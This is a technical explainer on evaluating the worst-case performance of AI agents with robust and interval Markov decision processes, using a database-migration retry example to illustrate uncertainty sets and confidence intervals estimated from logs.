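# Evaluating the robustness of AI agents when the outcomes of their actions are known only within a range

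## What it means to know an action's outcome only within a range

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and observes again. It may be a robot crossing a room, a controller holding a reactor at a steady temperature, or a language model issuing commands to a computer. Evaluators usually measure an agent by fixing the conditions, running it many times, and reporting an average, such as the share of tasks it finished. That average holds only for those conditions. A robustness evaluation covers a set of conditions and gives the lowest average the agent could have under any of them.

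Often nobody knows what an agent's action will lead to, or even exactly how likely each outcome is, but people can still put limits on the probabilities. They might know, for example, that a command succeeds between 60% and 80% of the time. Such ranges arise whenever people estimate probabilities from a finite record. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the usual case, in which an analyst takes the observed frequencies as a best guess and puts a confidence interval around each. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in a survey with the same title, add a case from formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Models there often have too many states to build in full, so analysts sample from them, which introduces sampling error.

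Errors in the estimated odds can matter because performance can depend heavily on the exact odds. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) warned that a decision rule that is optimal for the estimated odds may do much worse under the true ones.

### Known odds, unknown odds and bare lists

Someone about to roll a fair die knows the odds but not which face will come up. If they don't know how the die was made, they don't know the odds either. Iyengar, following a convention in decision analysis, calls the first case "uncertainty" and the second "ambiguity". But the field's standard name for a collection of candidate odds is "uncertainty set", even though it describes what Iyengar calls ambiguity.

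Chance averages out over many runs, but uncertainty about the success rate itself does not. If an agent's true success rate is 0.7, about 700 of a thousand runs will succeed. If the rate is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the share of runs that succeed will still be close to the true rate, which may be 0.6 rather than the middle of the range.

A list of possible outcomes without odds gives even less information. *Planning Algorithms* (2006), a textbook on planning for robots, treats uncertainty as interference from a second decision maker, called nature, which can be modelled in two ways. The section *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* explains that a planner with reliable odds, drawn from many trials and expected to hold in future, chooses the plan with the best average outcome, while a planner with only the list prepares for the worst outcome on it. Treating every outcome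 as equally likely would supply odds, but no data would support them. Preparing for the worst can also lead to poor choices. *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* gives the example of choosing between one euro in cash and a cheque for 1,000 euros that might bounce, where a strict worst-case planner takes the euro.

A set of probability distributions can represent each of these states of knowledge. If the odds are known exactly, the set has one member. If only the possible outcomes are known, it contains every distribution over them, including the one that puts all the probability on the worst outcome. A range of odds gives a set between these extremes, and a narrower range lets an evaluator make stronger guarantees.

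When the odds of an action's outcomes are known only within a range, the worst case is the worst average outcome that any odds in the range would give, not the worst outcome possible on a single run. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) describes the corresponding distinction in optimisation theory. In robust optimisation, the unknown data have no probabilities attached and are "only known to belong to a given uncertainty set" (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998, *Robust Convex Optimization*). In distributionally robust optimisation, the set contains probability distributions, and the planner guards against the one with the worst expected loss. An agent whose odds lie in a range faces the second kind of problem, because even under the worst odds in the range, the outcome of each run is still random.

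### A model of the agent, and the retry example

The standard model for an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A policy may use the entire history and may randomise, but the simplest kind always takes the same action in the same state.

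One small example will serve throughout. An agent has a single task, say moving customer records from an old database to a new one. Each attempt ends in success, in a harmless interruption after which the agent must retry, or in irreversible failure, for instance because the agent has overwritten the only copy. The policy is to retry until it finishes or fails. Nobody knows the exact odds, only these limits:

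| Result of one attempt | Lowest probability | Best guess | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Must retry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fails irreversibly | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

We can model this as an MDP with three states (working, finished, failed) and one action, to make an attempt. Once the agent reaches "finished" or "failed", it stays there. The reward is 1 on reaching "finished" and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward is the probability of success.

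A model with such limits is an interval MDP. Suilen and colleagues define it as having a lower and an upper bound on every transition probability, and the probabilities that leave a given state under a given action must add up to 1. This last condition rules out many combinations that fit the intervals in the table. If the agent finished with probability 0.6 and had to retry with probability 0.1, it would have to fail with probability 0.3, twice the permitted maximum, so that model is not in the set. The definition also requires a lower bound above zero for every transition that can occur, which the three intervals satisfy.

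The probability of a retry never exceeds 0.3, so the chance that the agent is still working after ten attempts is at most 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million. Practically every run therefore ends in success or permanent damage, and the success rate the operator can promise depends on how the runs divide between the two. A low chance of finishing reduces that rate. The effect of retries is less obvious, because each one brings another chance to finish and another chance to fail permanently. The calculation that settles this comes after the method is introduced.

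### Nominal value and worst-case value

Write π for the policy and P for one complete assignment of transition probabilities. The return is the total reward that the agent collects along a run, and R(π, P) is its expected value:

R(π, P) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In many models γ is just below 1. In the retry example it equals 1, because a late success is worth as much as an early one.

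The nominal value of the policy is R(π, P̂), where P̂ is the single best-guess model, in the example the one with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The uncertainty set, written 𝒫, is the collection of all models that the evaluator takes to be possible. An MDP whose transition probabilities lie somewhere in such a set is a robust MDP. The worst-case value is then

worst-case value of π = minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

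Nature, in this setting, is an imagined opponent who sees the policy, picks the model in 𝒫 that is worst for that policy, and keeps that model for the whole run. The opponent is a way of describing the minimum in the formula and does not imply that the environment is hostile. Grand-Clément proves that a worst model exists whenever 𝒫 is closed and bounded. Intervals that include their endpoints meet this condition. For other sets there may be no minimum, only a greatest lower bound that the policy's value approaches without reaching.

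Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an optimistic value, the result under the most favourable model in the set. Iyengar notes that the policy's value under any model in the set lies between the worst-case and optimistic values. So if the true model belongs to 𝒫, the agent's real performance cannot fall below the worst-case value. The nominal value gives no such guarantee, since the true odds may be less favourable than the best guess.

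### Evaluating a policy and searching for a better one

The worst-case value belongs to one given policy. Much of the work on robust MDPs has a different aim, to find the policy whose worst-case value is highest:

maximum over π of the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Grand-Clément calls the inner problem "policy evaluation" and the whole expression "the robust MDP problem". An evaluator needs to solve only the inner problem, because the agent's policy is already fixed.

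A three-state model from Grand-Clément's notes shows how far apart the two can be. From a starting state, the agent moves to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which gives none. It then returns to the start. Action A leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one. Action B swaps these probabilities. As an illustration, if p lies between 0.4 and 0.8 with a best guess of 0.6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the expected return from the start is about 4.74 times the chance of reaching the good state each round.

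A policy that always takes A has a nominal value of 0.6 × 4.74, or about 2.84. In the worst case, nature sets p to 0.4 and the value falls to about 1.89. A policy that tosses a fair coin between A and B reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, so its nominal and worst-case values are both about 2.37. No policy has a higher worst-case value, since nature can always set p to 0.5, where the choice of action makes no difference. A search for a robust policy would therefore find one worth 2.37 in the worst case, but an evaluator testing an agent that always takes A has to report 1.89. The fact that 2.37 is achievable on the task may be a reason to send the agent back to its designers, but it does not describe the agent that the operator is about to deploy.

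### Where the worst-case approach comes from

Judging decisions by their worst result predates these models, and Chen and Paschalidis trace it to the beginnings of game theory in the 1940s. The statistician Abraham Wald brought it into decision theory with his maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He gave a book-length account in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Silver's doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), introduced uncertain probabilities to the study of MDPs. Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) gave methods for a game against a hostile nature and for one with a friendly nature, along with a Bayesian alternative that starts from prior probabilities over the models. White and Eldeib's *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise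 Transition Probabilities* (1994) described the range of probabilities by linear inequalities, which suit both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. Givan, Leach and Dean's *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000) defined what most authors now call interval MDPs, restricting the range to simple upper and lower bounds so that the models could be solved efficiently.

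Iyengar complained that the earlier work, including Satia and Lave's, did not explain where the set of possible models should come from, and that its methods required at least ten times as much computation as ordinary ones. Two journal articles addressed both problems, Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). They built the sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that a worst-case calculation need take only slightly more computation than a nominal one. In a 2002 report, Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with obtaining the efficient computations first, but objects that their draft did not prove that its recursion yields the true worst-case value. A shorter version of their work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, refers readers to a longer report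 for the proof. It also gives a recursion for the worst-case value of a given policy, which is the quantity an evaluator needs.

### The steps of an evaluation

Since then, researchers have usually started with data, used it to build a set of possible parameters, and then considered the worst case within that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), a research paper that predates the two surveys of that name, uses a history of observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability chosen in advance. It then seeks the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. For an agent whose policy is already fixed, the evaluation goes as follows.

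1. Fix the policy and the result that counts, such as a success probability, a total reward or the avoidance of a dangerous state. A change to the agent's decision rule during the evaluation creates a new policy, and the work starts again.
2. Choose a form for the range. The evaluator decides which probabilities or disturbances are uncertain, and whether nature may set them independently of one another.
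3. Estimate the range from data and state its coverage, the probability that the resulting uncertainty set contains the true model.
4. Find the worst result that the range allows. In a finite model this can be an exact calculation. In a continuous system it is usually a bound on where the system can go. Where no tractable model exists, evaluators fall back on tests, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain.
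5. Examine what the agent does when the real outcome falls outside the range.
6. Compare the result with the requirement for deployment, and decide.

The evaluator has to set the requirement and the coverage before anyone sees the worst-case value. If a procedure produces sets with 95% coverage, then in at least 95% of its uses the agent's real value is no lower than the worst-case value computed exactly from the set. An evaluator who gets a disappointing value at the fourth step and goes back to narrow the range loses this guarantee, because the original procedure's coverage doesn't apply to the narrowed set.

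## Choosing a description of the range

After fixing the policy and the result that counts, the evaluator chooses the form of the uncertainty set. The forms differ in how much the evaluator must know to use them. The worst case will be needlessly bad if the form leaves out something the evaluator knows, but a form that requires more than they know leaves them to guess the rest.

### Outcomes without probabilities

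The least informative description is a list of the states that each action can lead to. Researchers in automated planning call planning with such lists fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, where "fully observable" means that the agent always sees the current state. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines two tests for policies in this setting.

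A policy is a "strong" solution if every branch reaches the goal. This test treats outcomes as adversarial, so any sequence of them may occur, including an endless series of interruptions. A policy is a "strong-cyclic" solution if the goal remains reachable from every state the policy can lead to. This weaker test allows loops because it assumes that outcomes are fair, meaning that if the agent returns to a state infinitely often, each listed outcome of its action there also occurs infinitely often. Under this assumption, an agent that keeps retrying eventually succeeds.

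Suppose an attempt in the retry example could only finish or be interrupted. The policy would fail the strong test, because endless interruptions could keep it from reaching the goal, but it would pass the strong-cyclic test. If irreversible failure is also possible, as in the original example, the policy fails both tests because no path leads from "failed" to "finished". It fails them whether permanent damage happens once in a million attempts or nine times in ten, so an operator who can accept some risk of damage needs probabilities to tell these cases apart.

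Even an agent that passes the strong-cyclic test may be of little use in practice. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) shows that, when the aim is to reach a goal eventually, assuming that outcomes are fair gives the same result as assuming that they are random. An agent can therefore pass even if it needs a million attempts on average to reach the goal.

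Fairness can also be the wrong assumption. If an attempt fails because the agent has the wrong password, every retry will fail. Rodriguez and colleagues let the modeller state which actions are fair, so a network timeout can count as fair and a rejected login as adversarial. Their method also covers conditional cases. For example, repeatedly removing items from a queue will eventually empty it, provided the agent doesn't keep adding more.

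### Actions whose effects are in doubt

A modeller may be unsure about something that doesn't depend on chance, such as whether a password is correct. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) presents a way to describe this kind of doubt. A planning model normally lists each action's preconditions, which must hold for the action to work, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. With this method, the modeller can mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls, so the modeller adds "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking one up.

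Each possible precondition or effect either belongs to the real model or doesn't, so K of them produce 2^K complete models. The method assumes that one of these is correct.

Their worked example has three facts, p₁, p₂ and p₃. Only p₂ is true at the start, and the goal is to make p₃ true. The plan is to take action a₁ and then a₂. Action a₁ makes p₂ and p₃ true, while a₂ requires p₂. The modeller doesn't know three things:

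- whether a₁ requires p₁
- whether a₂ makes p₃ true
- whether a₂ makes p₁ false.

This gives eight complete models. In the four where a₁ doesn't require p₁, a₁ achieves the goal and a₂ doesn't undo it. In the other four, a₁ has no effect because p₁ is false, so the plan succeeds only if a₂ makes p₃ true, which happens in two of them. Whether a₂ makes p₁ false never affects the outcome. The plan therefore succeeds in six of the eight models.

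Nguyen and colleagues define a plan's robustness as the total probability of the models in which it succeeds. The modeller gives each possible precondition or effect a weight, the probability that it is real, and the method treats them as independent. If all three weights are 0.5, every model has probability 1/8 and the robustness is 0.75. If the modeller thinks that a₁ requires p₁ with probability 0.9, the calculation becomes

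robustness = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The robustness of 0.75 is a weighted count of the models in which the plan works. The plan always works in six of the eight models and never works in the other two, so its worst-case probability of success is zero. For the same reason, a robustness of 0.75 does not mean that the plan would work in three runs out of four. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about the gripper, where repeated attempts would either all succeed or all fail. Trying again would help if the effect were random.

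We can get a worst case from the same example by putting a range on the weight. If the modeller will say only that a₁ requires p₁ with probability between 0.5 and 0.9, the robustness lies between 0.55 and 0.75, and an evaluator should report 0.55.

These figures also depend on two conventions. When the modeller gives no weight, the method uses 0.5, so a robustness of 0.75 may not be based on any evidence. The method also assumes that an action whose preconditions don't hold leaves everything unchanged. If such an action made the whole plan fail, the plan would succeed in only four models, and its robustness would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, or from 0.55 to 0.1 with the higher weight.

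The modeller must also know where the gaps in the model are. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot that delivers objects from a 3D printer and has to cool them first if they are hot. If its model has no concept of temperature, the robot can't distinguish hot objects from cool ones, and nobody will have marked "the object is cool" as a possible precondition. To look for such gaps, the method compares the robot's plans with human demonstrations, since a person who takes an apparently unnecessary step may know something that the model lacks.

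### Intervals on each probability

When outcomes vary by chance, the simplest numerical description is an interval for each probability, as in the retry example. The evaluator doesn't need to judge which values within an interval are more likely.

Intervals can't record links between probabilities, except that those for one action in one state must add up to 1. They also work poorly when it is unclear whether an outcome is possible. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains why the standard definition requires a positive lower bound for every transition that can occur. Many algorithms begin by working out which states can reach the goal, and this step is simpler if the same transitions exist in every model in the set. In the retry example, the lower bound of 0.05 on failure rules out the possibility that the agent never does permanent damage. An evaluator who suspects that a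 backup makes the damage reversible would need a lower bound of zero and an algorithm that allows it.

*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes a variant by Osogami that needs only one number, α, between 0 and 1. It caps each probability at its best guess divided by α. If α is 0.8, the upper limits in the retry example are 0.875 for finishing, 0.25 for retrying and 0.125 for failure. This is convenient when there is little information about individual outcomes. But an outcome whose best guess is zero stays impossible, whatever α is.

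Sometimes the uncertainty comes from an outside quantity, such as daily demand for a product, and the evaluator knows its mean and variance better than the odds of particular values. Ou and Bi describe sets that limit the mean and variance directly. They advise caution with these sets when the model contains only transition probabilities, because the mean and variance of a transition probability are hard to interpret.

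### Distance from a best guess

An evaluator who has a best guess for the whole distribution can describe the range as the set of all distributions within a chosen distance of that guess. This set is called a ball, and the chosen distance is its radius. The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured.

The L1 distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Moving 0.1 of probability from one outcome to another changes two entries by 0.1 each, so the L1 distance is 0.2. Every model that fits the intervals in the retry example lies within 0.2 of the best guess of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But the ball with that radius also contains the model 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, where failure is more likely than the intervals allow, and the model 0.8, 0.2 and 0, where failure never happens. An evaluator who knows the failure rate more precisely than the other two probabilities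 can't express that with a single radius.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model p from the best guess p̂ is

KL(p, p̂) = sum over outcomes i of pᵢ log(pᵢ / p̂ᵢ).

The divergence depends on relative changes in probability, so moving probability to a rare outcome increases it more than moving the same amount to a common one. In the retry example, moving 0.05 from finishing to retrying gives a divergence of about 0.008, while moving it from finishing to failure gives about 0.013. The L1 distance is 0.1 in both cases.

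A KL ball can leave out an outcome because nobody has seen it yet. Suppose an evaluator watches twenty attempts, of which fifteen finish, five end in an interruption and none does permanent damage. The observed frequencies are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For any model in which permanent damage is possible, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, so no KL ball around these frequencies can contain that model, however large its radius. Yet an agent that does permanent damage in one attempt out of ten has about a 12% chance of doing none in twenty attempts. An L1 ball with a radius of 0.1 around the same frequencies would allow a probability of permanent damage of up to 0.05.

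This limitation applies to only some φ-divergences, the family of measures to which KL belongs, although Ou and Bi say it applies to them in general. *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) includes the L1 distance and Burg entropy in the family. Burg entropy swaps p and p̂ in the KL formula, so an outcome whose best-guess probability is zero adds nothing to the sum, and a ball can contain models that give it positive probability. The limitation does apply to KL and the other φ-divergences whose formulas become infinite for such models, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains.

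The Wasserstein distance also takes account of how different the outcomes are. The evaluator assigns a difference to each pair of outcomes, such as the distance in metres between two positions of a robot. Each movement of probability from one outcome to another is then measured as the amount of probability moved times the difference between the two outcomes. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 0.1 of probability by one metre adds as much to this total as moving 0.01 by ten metres.

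*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that a Wasserstein ball with any positive radius contains distributions that give some probability to any outcome at a finite distance, including outcomes the evaluator has never observed. The ball also has simpler descriptions as special cases. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a radius of zero leaves only the best guess, while a radius as large as the greatest distance between outcomes admits every distribution over them, which amounts to a plain list of outcomes.

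The distances between outcomes are hard to choose when the outcomes have no natural scale. For example, it is unclear how much further an overwritten database is from a finished migration than an interrupted migration is. With a radius of 0.1, the failure probability can rise from zero to 0.02 if the distance to failure is 5, but only to 0.002 if the distance is 50. An evaluator who chooses this description should therefore report the distances as well as the radius.

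### Candidate environments and shared causes

Sometimes an agent will work in one of a few known settings. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. Suppose that the database in the retry example runs on a server that may be idle or busy:

| Server | Finishes | Must retry | Fails irreversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
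| Idle | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Busy | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Both models fit the original intervals, but the list also records that a low chance of finishing goes with a high chance of failure. The evaluator can calculate a fixed policy's value in each environment and report the lowest.

The list doesn't include a half-busy server, and testing the extremes may not be enough to cover that case. For example, suppose an agent succeeds only if two independent signals agree, and both signals have the same probability of being positive. The agent always succeeds when that probability is 0 or 1, but only half the time when it is 0.5.

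An evaluator may also have evidence about how common each environment is. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose chance of a safe flight depends on the weather, where historical records supply a probability for each kind of weather. The evaluator can then ask for a result that holds in at least 99% of cases. Like the weighted count of Nguyen and colleagues, this is less cautious than using the worst case over all possible weather.

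If the evaluator knows how the environments are related, a shared parameter can cover the cases in between. Let θ stand for the load on the server, from 0 when it is idle to 1 when it is busy, and suppose that

- probability of finishing = 0.8 − 0.2θ
- probability of a retry = 0.15 + 0.1θ
- probability of failure = 0.05 + 0.1θ.

A load of 0.5 gives the original best guess. The formulas exclude combinations that the intervals permit, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because no load produces them.

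Shared parameters are most useful when one cause affects several states. Ou and Bi give a medical example in which a patient's genes influence how the disease develops at every stage. With separate intervals, the worst case could combine one patient's genes at an early stage with another's later on, and so describe a patient who doesn't exist. Suilen and colleagues show how links narrow the set. With separate ranges for three transition probabilities, all three can vary independently. Only two can if one probability must always be twice another, and only one can if a single number determines all three.

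This description requires the evaluator to know both the formulas and the range of the parameter. Ou and Bi note that sensible parameter ranges are hard to determine in practice. If the formulas are wrong, the true model may lie outside the set even when the range of θ is correct. Links between states also make the worst case harder to compute, and the answer can depend on whether the load stays fixed during a run.

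### When the agent's choice is not carried out

The descriptions so far concern what an action leads to, but the chosen action may also not be carried out as intended. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, mention robots with faulty actuators and patients who forget their medication or take too much. The effects of the medicine may be well understood, but the patient may not take the recommended dose.

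Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two models of this problem, known as action-robust MDPs. In one, an adversary replaces the agent's action with another with probability α. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value in each state is

(1 − α) × value of the action the policy chooses + α × value of the worst available action,

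where both values take account of further replacements later in the run.

Suppose the migration agent also has permission to delete the old database. Its policy never does this, but deletion would be an irreversible failure. If the adversary can replace 1% of the agent's actions, it can raise the best-guess probability of failure at each step from 0.1 to 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01, or 0.109. An evaluation that covered only the effects of the actions the policy chooses would miss this risk. In the original example, the adversary would have no other action to substitute, because making an attempt is the only one available.

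The other model suits continuous actions, such as the force applied by a motor. The adversary always interferes, but only partly, and the system carries out (1 − α) times the agent's action plus α times the adversary's. If the agent applies 10 newtons forwards, the adversary applies 10 backwards and α is 0.1, the resulting force is 8 newtons forwards. Tessler and colleagues compare this model to a constant opposing force and the replacement model to a sudden push.

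They also prove that the replacement model is a special case of a robust MDP. Its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the effects of available actions, so it can't represent a disk that breaks down on its own. They motivate their approach partly by the difficulty of finding suitable sets of transition probabilities. A single α is easier to specify, but the evaluator still needs evidence for its value. An evaluator who combines the two kinds of uncertainty must avoid counting a fault twice. If the range for failure comes from runs in which the system sometimes garbled the agent's commands, that range already includes the effect of the garbling.

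### Matching the description to the situation

The right description also depends on what the evaluator wants to promise. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, considers an agent that acts once. The agent needs the full distribution of outcomes to get the best average result under known odds, but to secure a result with 95% probability, it needs only a suitable set of outcomes with a total probability of at least 95%, and can prepare for the worst outcome in that set. Similarly, an evaluator who only wants to promise that a single migration attempt has at least a 0.85 probability of doing no permanent damage needs just the upper limit of 0.15 on the probability of failure.

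An evaluator may need more than one of these descriptions for the same agent, since different actions can be uncertain in different ways.

| What the evaluator knows | Suitable description | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are | List of outcomes | The size of a risk |
| Which preconditions or effects may be missing from the model | Action model with possible preconditions and effects | Gaps that nobody has noticed |
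| Limits on the probability of each outcome | Intervals | Links between different actions or states |
| The approximate mean and variance of an outside quantity | Limits on the mean and variance | The odds of particular values |
| A best guess that gives every possible outcome some probability | KL ball | Outcomes whose best guess is zero |
| A best guess that may miss some outcomes | L1 ball | Greater confidence about some outcomes than others |
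| A best guess and a meaningful distance between outcomes | Wasserstein ball | Differences that the chosen distance ignores |
| A few settings in which the agent may work | Finite list of environments | Settings between or beyond those listed |
| A common cause and its effect on each probability | Shared parameters | Errors in the assumed formulas |
| How often, or how strongly, something interferes with the agent's actions | Action-robust MDP | Outcomes that no available action could produce |

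## Estimating the range from data

Evaluators usually estimate the limits of an interval MDP from logs. Each log entry records a state, the action the agent took there, and the state that followed. For each state and action, the evaluator calculates the share of attempts that led to each next state. These shares are the best guesses of the true probabilities, and the number of attempts determines how far the true probabilities may lie from them.

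Suppose the migration agent has made 240 attempts on disposable copies of the database. It finished in 168 of them, was interrupted in 48 and did permanent damage in 24. The observed shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the best guess in the original example.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the error allowance

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval. If the n attempts are independent and have the same odds, the true probability of an outcome lies within c of its observed share with probability at least 1 − d, where

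c = sqrt(ln(2/d) / (2n)).

The number d is the error allowance, the highest probability of a miss that the evaluator will accept for this interval. The retry example has three intervals, and the uncertainty set contains the true model only if all three are right. If each misses with probability at most d, the chance that at least one misses is at most 3d. To get 95% coverage for the whole set, the evaluator therefore gives each interval an allowance of 0.05/3. With 240 attempts,

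c = sqrt(ln(120) / 480) ≈ 0.10.

The probability of finishing then lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the probability of a retry between 0.1 and 0.3, and the probability of failure between 0 and 0.2. In the worst model in this set (the next section explains how to find it), an attempt finishes with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.2, so the worst-case success rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If 1,000 attempts gave the same shares, c would be about 0.049 and the worst-case success rate about 0.81. The nominal success rate is 0.875 in both cases.

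Halving the half-width c takes four times as many attempts, and a half-width of 0.01 would take about 24,000. Adding more intervals increases the number of attempts much less. In a model with 10,000 uncertain transitions, each interval is allowed an error probability of 0.05/10,000, and a half-width of 0.10 takes about 645 attempts instead of 240. But the evaluator needs that many attempts for every action in every state. If the logs contain no attempts at an action, the range for each outcome's probability remains 0 to 1.

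### Exact intervals for rare outcomes

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width whether an outcome occurs half the time or one time in ten. It therefore needs more data than necessary when the outcome is rare, because the observed share of a rare outcome varies less from sample to sample. The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses the binomial distribution directly. If an outcome occurred k times in n attempts, the upper limit is the outcome probability at which the chance of k or fewer occurrences is exactly d/2. The lower limit is the outcome probability at which the chance of k or more occurrences is exactly d/2.

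| Attempts | Interval | Range for failure | Worst-case success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Hoeffding | 0 to 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 240 | Clopper-Pearson | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | Hoeffding | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | Clopper-Pearson | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.84 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, the evaluator would need about 665 attempts to reach the 0.80 that the exact intervals give with 240.

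Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared the methods that suit this task. They found the Clopper-Pearson interval narrowest for probabilities near 0 or 1, and a corrected version of the Wilson score interval narrowest near one half. They warn that several textbook intervals, including the uncorrected Wilson score, either miss the true probability too often in small samples or reach the stated coverage only on average over all possible probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals because they are typically narrower, while *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality.

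### What zero failures show

Suppose that the agent makes 100 attempts and does no permanent damage. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can spend the whole allowance on that side, and the exact limit is

1 − d^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The evaluator can therefore claim, with 95% coverage, that at most 3% of attempts do permanent damage. The result does not show that the agent is safer than that. An agent that does permanent damage in 1% of its attempts still has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without doing any. To support a limit of 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without permanent damage.

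However many attempts pass without an outcome occurring, they cannot show that it is impossible. This matters most when a result depends on the very long run, as *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains with a coin. If someone keeps tossing it forever, heads will eventually come up with probability 1 if heads has any chance at all, and with probability 0 otherwise. No finite series of tails shows which is true. Similarly, an agent that has been interrupted a hundred times in a row, and cannot fail permanently, may be certain to succeed eventually or certain never to.

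*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common workaround of assuming that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.05 and the lower limits on the probabilities of the outcomes seen so far add up to 0.96, at most 0.04 remains, which is too little for an unseen outcome. This argument does not exclude outcomes rarer than the minimum, so the evaluator has to justify the minimum from knowledge of the system.

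### One bound for a whole distribution

The evaluator can also estimate all the outcomes of an action together, as a ball around the observed shares. An inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 gives the radius in L1 distance. For k outcomes, the true distribution lies within

r = sqrt(2 ln((2^k − 2)/d) / n)

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − d. In the retry example, k is 3 and the whole allowance of 0.05 goes to the one ball, so r is about 0.20 with 240 attempts. Nature can then move 0.10 of probability from finishing to failure, and the worst-case success rate is again 0.75.

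With more outcomes, the two descriptions can give very different results. Take an action with ten outcomes, each with an observed share of 0.1 in 240 attempts. The ball allows up to about 0.144 of probability to move between outcomes, while Hoeffding intervals allow each outcome's probability to vary by about 0.112. If one outcome is bad, its probability can reach 0.212 with the intervals and 0.244 with the ball. If five are bad, their combined probability can reach 1 with the intervals, since each can rise to 0.2 while the good outcomes fall to zero. The ball limits the combined probability of the bad outcomes to 0.644.

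Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer to estimate each probability separately, because the L1 method works poorly with many outcomes and gives the same result as Hoeffding's inequality when there are only two. The L1 ball still helps in the example with five bad outcomes.

### What the guarantee covers

A set with 95% coverage gives a lower bound on the agent's real value that holds with probability at least 95%. The probability may be higher, since the bound can hold even when the set misses the true model, for instance when the real failure rate is below the interval. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) proves the 95% guarantee for any policy. Whenever the set contains the true model, the bounds for all policies hold together, so an evaluator can compare several agents on the same set without dividing the error allowance again.

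The 5% allows only for bad luck in sampling. If all 240 attempts took place at night on an idle server, it does not apply to a busy server in the daytime. More attempts at night would narrow the intervals without making them apply to the daytime. The test copies may also be smaller or cleaner than the real database. Attempts that share a hidden cause are also not independent, so fifty failures in a row from one expired password provide roughly as much information as a single failure.

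An evaluator who needs only the success rate under the logged conditions may not need intervals for each transition. The 192 complete runs ended in 168 finishes and 24 failures, and an exact 95% interval for the success rate has a lower limit of about 0.82, slightly tighter than the 0.80 in the table. As Kueffner and colleagues point out, sampling whole runs is often quicker when a model leaves no choice of action, and fixing the policy removes that choice. Estimates for each transition are more useful when the policy may change, when data on different steps come from different logs, or when an engineer knows something about a particular step.

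### Narrower ranges from the same data

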